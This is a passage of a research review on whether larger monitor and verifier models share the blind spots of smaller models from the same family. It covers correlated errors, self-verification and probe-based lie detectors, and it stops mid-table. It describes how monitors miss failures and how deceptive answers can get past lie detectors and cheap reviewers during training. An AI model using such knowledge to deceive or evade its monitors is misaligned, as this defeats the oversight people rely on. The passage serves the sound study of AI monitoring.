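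The evaluator therefore needs a control monitor from another family, with the same miss and false-alarm rates as the large sibling. If the small monitor also misses 83% of the failures the control misses, difficulty explains that much overlap, and only a higher percentage for the sibling points to the family. The rates must match because all of these measures depend on them. Even a well-matched control is imperfect, because it may do poorly on different types of failure or have trained on much of the same web text as the sibling. The comparison shows what belonging to one family adds to what most language models share.

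*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models in the study as the control. It compares how often two models agree on wrong answers with a baseline built from the pair's error rates and how often the remaining models, when wrong, pick the same answer as each other. The baseline therefore accounts for questions where one wrong answer is especially tempting. Each model answers every question five times, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single run.

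Repeated runs also show how much a model's errors overlap from one run to the next. An overlap of 60% between siblings is close to the run-to-run overlap if each model matches itself 65% of the time, but far below it if each does so 95% of the time. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares classification errors between models, and in one of its tasks the two highest overlaps were between a model and the same model with a different prompt.

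### Agreement across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from a broad test of academic knowledge, using data from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face data covered 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

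They then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to this agreement. On Hugging Face, the estimated agreement is 0.398 for two models with different developers and architectures but otherwise average features. A shared architecture adds 0.076 and a shared company adds 0.066, so the estimate for two models that share both is 0.54. A difference in size lowers agreement by about 0.02 for each standard deviation, which is evidence that size affects how a family errs, though the effect is small.

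The 0.076 for a shared architecture does not isolate the effect of design, because the Hugging Face set includes many fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Two versions of one base model share their original weights and training data as well as their architecture, so some models counted as different may be nearly identical. On Helm, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is consistent with the vision model being an extension of the text model. An operator who replaced the 70B with the 90B to monitor text would have a nominally larger model that makes almost the same mistakes. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, agreed on 99.9% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them, so a control from another family may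 be less independent than it appears.

More accurate models also agree more often when wrong, whatever their family. On Helm, the rate of agreement when wrong is about 0.135 higher for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a company adds only 0.022. On Hugging Face, accuracy adds about 0.05, while sharing a company and architecture adds 0.142. How much family matters relative to accuracy therefore depends heavily on which models a study includes. Helm consists mostly of models from large developers, so it is closer to the choice a company faces when it picks a monitor.

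The choice of questions and mistakes in the answer key might help explain why accurate models agree more when they are wrong. The questions they still get wrong may each have a single very tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer will appear to share an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct, and that it doesn't allow for some questions being harder.

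The multiple-choice format can also make models agree. If two models tend to guess "C" when unsure, they will share wrong answers without sharing a misconception. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. This pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement among accurate models. It is more of a concern when comparing a tiny model with larger models from the same family.

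The task in Kim and colleagues' paper that most resembles monitoring is scoring how well a résumé fits a job. Twenty models scored 1,800 pairs of résumés and jobs, and the researchers measured the models' errors against human ratings on the pairs they had labelled by hand. Errors from different companies' models correlated at about 0.65. Being from the same company added 0.02 to the correlation, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. When models rate something instead of answering a question, most of the overlap in their errors may have little to do with model family, though human ratings of a résumé are subjective and could account for some of it.

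### Similarity to the judge, and convergence with capability

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 models to about 8,700 exam questions, without an answer key. They used CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

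Accurate models tend to resemble good judges, so part of this preference is deserved. To remove that part, Goel and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely marks follow similarity once the accuracy of the judged model is held fixed:

| Family | Smaller judge | Larger judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.60 (7B) | 0.43 (32B), 0.42 (72B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65 (8B) | 0.45 (70B) |
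| Gemma 2 | 0.65 (9B) | 0.65 (27B) |

These figures concern a judge's resemblance to the model it judges, not the overlap between two judges, but they do track one bias across models of the same family. The larger judges show a weaker link in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, while nothing changes in Gemma 2. Neither pattern is certain. With about 39 judged models, the rough 95% intervals for the smallest and largest Qwen judges overlap (0.35 to 0.77 and 0.12 to 0.65). Gemma's larger model is also only three times the size of its smaller one, compared with roughly nine or ten times in the other two families. The bias remained detectable in every judge, including those where greater size seems to have reduced it.

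More broadly, Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids the problem in the example of nested misses, and because they excluded pairs from the same developer, a shared developer can't explain the trend.

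Confidence might explain part of the trend. A model with low confidence has a low CAPA even with itself, so if more capable models are more confident, their CAPA would rise without any change in which questions they get wrong. However, the trend also appeared in a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities and in plain error consistency, so confidence can't fully explain it.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that average similarity was about the same at every level, rising slightly for the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty is not a significant confounder. But this only shows that, averaged over all models, similarity doesn't depend much on difficulty. A more direct test would check whether similarity still rises with capability among questions of equal difficulty.

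If the convergence is real, it makes inheritance within a family harder to detect and less distinctive. A large monitor might repeat its small sibling's misses and also share them with strong models from every other developer. In that case the family is not the source of the problem, and going outside it would help less than an operator might hope. (For how often two monitors miss the same failure, see "A larger monitor compared with a second monitor from another family".)

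### Direct comparisons between families

The studies from 2025 used models that developers have since replaced, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and Goel and colleagues' judges had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning. *FinGREAT* includes much newer ones. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying financial passages and compared their errors on the same 483 examples:

| Pair | Errors shared | Errors by either model | Jaccard overlap |
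|---|---|---|---|
| The two leading Qwen models | 60 | 94 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-12B | 58 | 100 | 58.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 43 | 62.8% |

The first two pairs come close to the control described above. The two counts in each row add up to the pair's total errors, an average of 77 per model for the Qwen pair and 79 for Qwen and Gemma. At nearly the same accuracy, the Qwen pair shares only two more errors than Qwen and Gemma do. Both overlaps are far above the roughly 9% that unrelated errors would give. Claude and GPT, the leading models from two rival companies, share 27 errors, where chance would give two or three. One pair of each kind can't establish how much family matters in general, but most of the overlap here clearly doesn't depend on the models being from the same family.

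The most detailed test of a family effect also found little evidence of one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. The errors of two models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for two models from different families (p = 0.36).

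A few problems with extreme answers weaken this null result. The answers run from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and the extreme ones push every correlation up, which leaves little room for a family effect to show. When Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of those problems, the average correlation between models dropped to 0.64–0.67, but the family comparison uses the higher, uncorrected figures.

Their definition of a family is also broad, apparently covering every Qwen model from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.6. Models of the same generation are closer to what an operator means by a larger model from the same line. Pairs from the same generation correlated more strongly than other pairs (0.871 against 0.824, p = 0.02), which suggests a small family effect rather than none. However, judging by the list of models, this comparison seems to rest on just six pairs, three within Qwen2.5 and three within Qwen3, and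 it is one of many exploratory tests.

The same study shows a systematic error that persists in larger models of the same family. All 15 models overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this as the slope of a model's error against the true answer. A slope of −0.37, for example, means that each tenfold increase in the true answer shifts the model's error by 0.37 orders of magnitude toward underestimation.

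| Model | Answers within half an order of magnitude | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8% | −0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.0% | −0.37 |

From the 3B to the 72B Qwen model, the share of good estimates doubles, but the slope changes only a little, and hardly at all after 7B. This resembles a monitor that improves overall but keeps one weakness. The weakness isn't specific to Qwen, though, since the slopes of all 15 models lie between −0.21 and −0.48. It also isn't necessarily a defect, because guessing towards the middle of the range is sensible when unsure of an answer. The 72B model ran in a compressed, 4-bit form, and the prompts varied somewhat between models.

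Asking a model again barely helped with any of these errors. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. About 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors came from differences between problems and 9% from differences between runs. These models resemble the consistent monitor much more than the erratic one, but they answered without extended reasoning, and models that reason for longer might vary more between runs.

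The family effect appears larger in models that process images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models question by question and found an average correlation in accuracy of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. A significance test over all 136 pairs gave p < 0.001, but each model appears in 16 of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The difference from the Fermi study might come from the task, the measure or the models. One possible explanation is that models in a family often share an image encoder, and an encoder that loses a detail would cause the same error in every model that uses it.

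High error overlap between models from different companies can also be partly an artefact. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, several times the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for human forecasters. But a forecast's error depends on the outcome as well as the forecaster. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, however different their reasons. Monitors' errors can overlap for a similar reason when a case could reasonably go either way but the evaluator counts only one verdict as correct.

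### Whether the same types of error recur

All of these comparisons measure whether models fail on the same items. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) instead compared the kinds of mistake that small and large siblings make, which is closer to the idea of a blind spot as a category of error. They had small Qwen and Llama models solve about 15,000 mathematics problems, five times each. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each wrong solution with up to five failure modes, such as a missing constraint or a skipped logical step, and the researchers merged similar labels. They did the same for the errors of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, then compared how often each failure mode occurred in the small and large models.

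| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation of failure modes | Shared among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 8 |
| Three Qwen models combined | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Three Llama models combined | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Three Llama models combined | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 | 4 |
| Three Qwen models combined | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 | 4 |

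A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicts the pattern of failures in a Qwen model almost fifty times larger much better than three Llama models combined do. This is the strongest evidence of a family effect in any of these studies.

However, the comparison uses each failure mode's share of a model's errors, so it doesn't show how often the model makes that error. If skipped steps account for 20% of errors in both models, and the large one makes a quarter as many errors, it also skips steps a quarter as often. The two profiles can match exactly even if the large model makes every type of error much less often.

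If a larger model kept one blind spot while its other errors disappeared, its error profile would look less like the smaller model's. In the earlier example, failure types A, B and C made up 53%, 27% and 20% of the small monitor's misses, but 20%, 20% and 60% of the large one's. A survey like Wu and colleagues' would have found a poor match there, even though the large monitor kept the blind spot for type C. The close match they found fits better with a family whose errors all become rarer at a similar rate as models grow, so that relative weaknesses persist but every type of error declines. Checking this would require the rate of each failure mode and the number of chances to make it.

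The labels seem fairly reliable. On 100 examples, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.74 between GPT-4o-mini and human annotators, not far below the 0.80 between humans. But style might influence a model's labels. If Qwen models of all sizes lay out their solutions in the same way, their errors could get similar labels even when the underlying mistakes differ.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether large models do better when their prompts include examples of small models' mistakes with written critiques. On a standard mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.5% with five ordinary examples, 82.3% with critiques of Llama's mistakes and 84.0% with critiques of Qwen's. Llama-3.1-70B did best with critiques of Llama's mistakes. The gains are small, but they suggest that models of one family share some weaknesses that are less common in other families. They also show that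 a better prompt can reduce some of these weaknesses without new weights or a new design. When a larger monitor replaces a smaller one, it may be worth collecting the smaller one's known misses and describing them in the larger one's prompt.

None of these studies reports the nested share for a small and a large model from the same family, with a model of matched accuracy from another family as the control. Computing it for exam questions should take little work, since Kim and colleagues have released their data. For monitoring, an evaluator would need to run both monitors on a large set of failures at the same false-alarm rate.

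### Why correlated errors don't reveal their cause

Models of one family may make the same errors because they share design or training, because a question is hard or ambiguous, or because the answer key is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for problems on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key, and found 29 out of 529. The answers to four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 reduced the average shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause in their data. Similar training text and the nature of the problems remain possible causes, but the study's correlations can't separate their effects.

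Wu and colleagues suggest that failure modes recur across sizes because the models share design and training choices, but they call this explanation plausible but not established. Goel and colleagues note that showing a causal effect of similarity would require making one model less like another without making it worse, and that nobody yet has a good method for this.

Their paper does contain a small test that separates family from architecture. Falcon3, a family from the Technology Innovation Institute, includes both an ordinary transformer and a version of Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at it. Goel and colleagues compared these two 7B models with each other and with transformers from two other families, using CAPA:

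| Pair | Same family | Same basic design | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | Yes | No | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | No | No | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | No | No | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | No | Yes | 0.024 | 0.158 |

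Among the base models, the two Falcon3 models are the most similar, although one is a transformer and the other uses the Mamba architecture. Goel and colleagues take this to suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned models fit that interpretation less well. Among them, the Falcon3 transformer is more similar to the Llama and Mistral transformers than to the Falcon3 Mamba model, so a shared architecture goes with more similarity than a shared family does.

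Instruction tuning raises every figure in the table, which suggests that post-training makes models more alike across families, perhaps because developers use similar data for it. Tuned models' greater confidence could also explain some of the rise, since CAPA uses the probabilities models assign to their answers. Goel and colleagues matched the Llama and Mistral models to the Mamba model on accuracy but did not report doing so for the Falcon3 transformer, and the two Falcon3 models may differ in training as well as design.

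## Larger verifiers judging answers from their own family

Shared errors also matter when one model checks the other. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B says that a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up where it started, when it actually ends up 4% lower. Models tend to write answers to which they assign a high probability, so most of a model's errors are wrong answers that it rated as likely. If Qwen2.5-7B checks its own answer, it will probably make the same mistake and approve it. A model from the same family, trained on the same text, is more likely than an unrelated model to share the error, but one ten times the size is also more likely than Qwen2.5-7B to avoid it. When a company moves to a larger verifier from the monitored model's own family, the miss rate depends on which effect is stronger.

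A larger verifier may miss a smaller model's errors even on tasks it can solve itself. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that, across multiple benchmarks and model families, models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks.

### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks covering school and competition mathematics, logic, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and academic knowledge. Their main comparison used 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each verifier read a problem and an answer, reasoned about them, and called the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers averaged the results separately for verifiers judging their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families.

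They also wanted to know how much a verifier would help if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Their measure, verifier gain, is the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the solver's accuracy. If the solver has accuracy a, and the verifier has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, then:

precision = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m]

A made-up example shows why gain and accuracy can move in opposite directions. A solver gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. The smaller verifier has a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 40%, while the larger one has rates of 5% and 55%.

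| | Smaller verifier | Larger verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Verifier accuracy | 72% | 75% |
| Precision | 75% | 72% |
| Verifier gain | 15 points | 12 points |

The larger verifier is more accurate because it rejects far fewer right answers, but it also accepts more wrong ones. An operator who chose it for its accuracy would get worse answers.

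### How the results changed with size and family

Lu and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Accuracy improved consistently with size, even though the miss rate was erratic and often rose, for example when DeepSeek models judged other models from their own family.

Better problem-solvers tended to accept more wrong answers than weaker ones only when they judged their own answers or those of other models in their family. When they judged other families, they accepted slightly fewer. The gain from checking answers was smallest when models judged themselves, somewhat larger within families, and largest across families. In Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the stronger and more recent families, models gained almost nothing from checking their own work.

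The better models accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families, so any extra leniency they have must depend on whose answers they are judging. General leniency would otherwise be a possible explanation, because these verdicts are yes or no, without the fixed false-alarm rate that a fair comparison needs.

Another difficulty is that when a larger model checks its own answers, the solver is larger too. Larger solvers are usually more accurate, which limits the possible gain. A solver with 90% accuracy can't improve by more than 10 points. If the smaller verifier in the table judged such a solver with the same error rates, the gain would drop from 15 points to less than 5. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would raise the miss rate even if the verifier had no bias towards its own answers.

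The within-family averages leave out self-checking, so the largest model in a family judges only smaller models and the smallest judges only larger ones. If stronger models make subtler errors, this should make the largest verifier look better than it is, which makes it more surprising when the miss rate still rises with verifier size. The cross-family results are easier to interpret because all the verifiers in one family judge the same solvers.

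Lu and colleagues don't group models by ancestry, however. The four DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, so a DeepSeek model judging Qwen2.5 counts as cross-family even though the two are closely related. Much of the advantage of using a verifier from another family may therefore come from differences in post-training. A study that grouped models by their original weights could find a larger or smaller advantage.

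### Why checking one's own work might stop helping

Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons why strong models gain so little from checking themselves. First, reasoning models may already check their work while solving a problem. Their final errors would then be the ones the first check missed, and a second check by the same model would probably miss many of them too. Second, post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If nearly all of its attempts give the same answer, even a good verifier has little to choose from.

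Their comparison of models before and after post-training suggests that training plays a role. Post-training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% in Qwen2.5 and 35.4% in Qwen3. In both families it also raised the miss rate and lowered the gain when models judged themselves, but it made them better at verifying other families' answers. The models' size and design stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. But post-training also changed the answers the models had to check, so the higher miss rate might come from subtler errors, a stronger bias or both.

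Lu and colleagues also measured directly how similar the solutions from 12 of the smaller models were. They turned each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the solver's solutions with the verifier's. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Goel and colleagues found a related bias in judges after controlling for the accuracy of the judged model. Lu and colleagues don't control for this here, so some of their correlation might arise because strong solvers write similar solutions and also make errors that are hard to catch.

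Gains were also larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic than in tasks that depend on knowledge. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed grid against the rules, but checking an obscure fact usually requires knowing it. A larger model from the same family might help with facts because it has memorized more of the same training text, but it is less likely to help if that text is wrong.

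*The Self-Verification Cliff* repeats part of this work with newer models on 86 competition problems. GPT-5.4-mini answered 54.7% of the problems correctly in at least one of eight attempts, but only 41.9% when it had to pick the best attempt itself. This gap was larger for the stronger of the two models tested. A stronger verifier from another family improved selection by 3.5 percentage points (three problems), and a weaker one made it worse by 2.3 points (two problems). The results agree with those of Lu and colleagues, but two models are too few to establish that the gap widens with capability.

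### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether stronger models' errors are harder to spot. They studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers every question and a verifier decides which answers to replace with an expensive model's. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B solved school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged their solutions without seeing the correct answers.

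GPT-4o-mini missed 12% of the 0.5B model's errors (95% interval 8–17%) and 55% of the 14B model's (44–66%). The miss rate levelled off from 7B upward, with no clear differences between the three largest models. GPT-4o-mini was the only verifier and came from a different family, so a shared family can't explain the increase. Rajput and colleagues attribute the increase to stronger models making more convincing errors.

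There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that capable models from different developers make more similar errors, as Goel and colleagues found. GPT-4o-mini's errors may have been more like Qwen2.5-14B's than the 0.5B model's, even though GPT-4o-mini is from a different family. The other is mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 10 of 1,000 problems, a strong solver that gets all 10 right will appear to have made 10 errors. Those 10 would make up 2% of the apparent errors for a model with 500 and 20% for a model with 50. A verifier that correctly accepted these answers would appear to have missed errors. Mistakes in the key would have to be common to explain the whole increase, but they could explain some of it.

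Whatever the cause, the increase makes self-checking a poor test of how verifiers improve with size. If Qwen2.5-14B misses more of its own errors than Qwen2.5-0.5B does, some of the difference might also appear if an unrelated verifier judged both models' answers. Measuring the effect of verifier size requires giving every verifier the same answers.

Rajput and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which three OpenAI models judged Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to 200 harder mathematics problems:

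| Verifier | Share of wrong answers missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 32–53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 2–12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9% | 4–17% |

The two stronger verifiers missed far fewer errors, and the difference between them is within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 flagged 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. It caught about 74 of the roughly 78 wrong answers, so about 18 of its 92 flags must have been false alarms, which means it wrongly flagged about 15% of the correct answers. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier loses the cascade's savings because it sends almost half the questions to the expensive model. But even a perfect verifier would have sent 39%, so most of that cost comes from the 7B model's errors.

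The comparison doesn't hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so some of GPT-4.1's advantage over GPT-4o-mini might come from stricter judging. The three verifiers differ in generation and training as well as capability, and none belongs to the Qwen family. The experiment shows that better verifiers can catch most of what a weak one misses, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't test a larger model from the same family. Rajput and colleagues used a single seed for all their experiments with real models. They point out that this matters less for these two experiments, which involved no training, than for their attempts to improve the cheap model.

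In those attempts, they fine-tuned the cheap model on better answers to questions where the verifier had rejected its answer, which made the model worse. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, the true error rate of the cascade's answers rose from 14% to 32%, while the estimated rate stayed near 3% because GPT-4o-mini counted every error it missed as a correct answer. An operator who used a larger sibling to audit a smaller monitor would have the same problem with any failures that both miss, so some labels have to come from a source independent of both monitors.

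Even if the training had worked, it would have acted directly only on errors the verifier caught. Suppose the cheap model starts with a 40% error rate and the verifier misses 30% of the errors. Fixing every error the verifier catches leaves an error rate of 12%, unless the training also fixes some of the missed ones. In a simulation where training did improve the model, this calculation gave a minimum of 33%, but the delivered error rate settled at 25%, so a good part of the benefit came from fixing errors the verifier missed.

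### Errors that a model makes every time

Verifier gain can overstate how much retrying helps when a solver keeps making the same error. Suppose a solver is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest, and a verifier accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are right, so the formula gives a gain of 17 points. But retrying achieves nothing, because the solver's new answers to the problems it gets wrong are also wrong. Lu and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the solver always has some chance of being right, but a 1% chance would barely help. In their test, with up to nine attempts per problem, the overall trends did follow the formula.

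Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are on science and trivia questions for Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B and Llama models from 1B to 70B. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more at random. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As a result, repeated errors made up a growing share of the total, much as type C did in the invented two-monitor example at the start.

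A stable count of repeated errors doesn't show that the 72B model inherits the 3B model's repeated errors, because the errors themselves could change. Suppose the 3B model makes 100 repeated errors and 400 others. The 72B model could fix 60 of the repeated ones and start giving 60 of the other wrong answers every time. It would still make 100 repeated errors, but only 40 of them would be the same. It is plausible that the 72B model would start repeating some of the other errors, because larger models often vary less between attempts. Comparing the errors question by question would show how many the two models share.

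Tan and colleagues report one overlap between families. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on just 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. They take this as evidence that repeated errors are specific to each model. However, the Llama model is five times larger, and the figure leaves out questions that it got wrong in a different way or only some of the time. Without the same figure for Qwen2.5-72B, we can't separate the effect of family from that of size.

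### Whether a larger sibling can detect them

Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors and scored each by its AUROC (the AUC introduced earlier), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The score doesn't depend on a threshold, so a lenient verifier can do as well as a strict one.

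For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, three methods that use only that model gave these results:

| Method | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.478 | 0.825 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.616 | 0.759 |
| Probe on the model's internal activations | 0.825 | 0.889 |

The probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether an answer was wrong. Disagreement between answers is useless for detecting repeated errors, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the probe did much better than asking the model, even though both relied on the same 7B network. The probe had the benefit of labelled examples, but one trained only on the trivia questions still scored 0.749. Qwen2.5-7B's activations evidently contain information about its repeated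 errors that its own verdict barely reflects, so a lack of parameters can't explain this part of the shortfall.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B judged its own answers less accurately on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (AUROC 0.667) than on difficult science questions (0.886). A model that has absorbed a misconception can easily repeat it when checking an answer. On the misconception questions, the 1.5B model scored 0.548 with the standard prompt and 0.620 when the prompt framed the task as an audit. The larger model did better, but changing the prompt's wording removed part of its lead. Each model judged its own answers, so the scores reflect differences in both solving and verifying.

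Tan and colleagues avoid this problem in their most relevant experiment. They gave four other models Qwen2.5-7B's answers and trained a probe on each model's activations. The set contained only repeated errors and correct answers to the science questions, so its errors are the ones most likely to fool a verifier that tends to make the same mistakes.

| Model that reads the answer | Family | AUROC of its probe | Combined with Qwen2.5-7B's own probe |
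|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Going from a 3B model to the largest in the same family raises the score by about 0.06, while changing family at a similar size raises it by at most 0.005. If resemblance to the solver made these errors hard to detect, Qwen2.5-72B should have done clearly worse than Llama-3.1-70B, and it didn't. Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family. Their results support choosing a larger verifier much more strongly than changing family, although Llama models have a small advantage when probes are combined.

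The experiment has only one solver and one set of questions, and the paper gives no margins of error. Llama-3.1-70B also labelled which answers were correct, which might have favoured its own probe. The effect was probably small, because the model had the reference answers and a manual check found one disagreement in 300. Correcting for any advantage would bring the two families' results even closer together.

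A more serious limit is that the probes measure what a model's activations contain, while a deployed monitor usually gives a verdict in words. Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were much worse than its probe, and Qwen2.5-72B's might be too. Such a gap could reconcile Tan and colleagues' results with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that larger verifiers often accepted more wrong answers from models in their own family. The larger model's activations may contain the information needed to reject an answer that the model still approves. If so, an operator with access to the weights could try a probe before looking for a verifier from another family. Because the score is averaged across all repeated errors, it also doesn't show whether some particular kind, such as misconceptions common in the training text, remains as hard for the 72B model as for the 3B.

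## How the miss rate moves as a monitor grows

To find out whether a larger monitor keeps a smaller one's blind spots, an evaluator needs a separate miss rate for each category of failure at several model sizes. Most studies of monitors instead report one overall miss rate per model, which usually falls as model size increases.

### Where larger monitors did better

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, covers the widest range of model sizes. The researchers used a lie detector to help train Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. The detector is a probe that reads activations from the model's middle layer. Answers it flags go to a reliable but expensive reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer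 that a plausible lie can fool. The reviewers' preferences train a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. A lie can therefore earn a high reward if it gets past both the detector and the cheap reviewer.

With the detector set to catch 99% of the deceptive answers in the training data, undetected deception after training was 34% for the 1B Llama model and 14% for the 405B. It also fell with size in the Qwen family. The trend was clear in both families when the detector caught at least 80% of deceptive answers, and noisier below that.

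The detector's miss rate is a different measure from both figures. The researchers fixed it at 1% on the training data at every size, but it must have been much higher on the trained models' own answers. If 14% of all answers are lies the detector misses, it misses at least 14% of the lies, and more if some of the answers are honest.

The study also can't show how a larger detector would change the results for a fixed monitored model, because the detector, the reward model and the trained model all grew together. Larger models are easier to probe, but as reward models they can also better learn what fools the cheap reviewer. The net effect was favourable. Hollinsworth and colleagues report results by family, size and threshold, but not by type of lie.

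At a fixed model size, the probe's training data had a large effect on false alarms. With a threshold that caught 90% of deceptive answers, the probe for the 70B Llama model wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest ones. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14%. For the 32B Qwen model, changing the training data raised the rate from 1.9% to at least 43%. To keep false alarms to 1%, an operator would have to raise the threshold for all of these probes except the first, and they would then miss more lies.

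OpenAI gives only a total for each monitor. In its tests, extra reasoning improved monitors of o4-mini faster when they could read o4-mini's chain of thought. OpenAI also found that, at similar capability, a large model that reasoned briefly was harder to monitor than a small one that reasoned at length. If an operator enlarges both the monitor and the monitored model, the miss rate could rise or fall.

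*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a small monitor's results by category. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to judge whether a stated behaviour shaped a model's reasoning, and tested it on nearly 16,000 reasoning traces across 11 categories. They described each behaviour both specifically (whether a particular authority cue moved the model towards answer B) and broadly (whether the model was sycophantic). The score is the share of real cases caught multiplied by the share of sound cases passed, times 100. Each cell below gives the score for the specific description, then the broad one.

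| Category | OwlSight (4B) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
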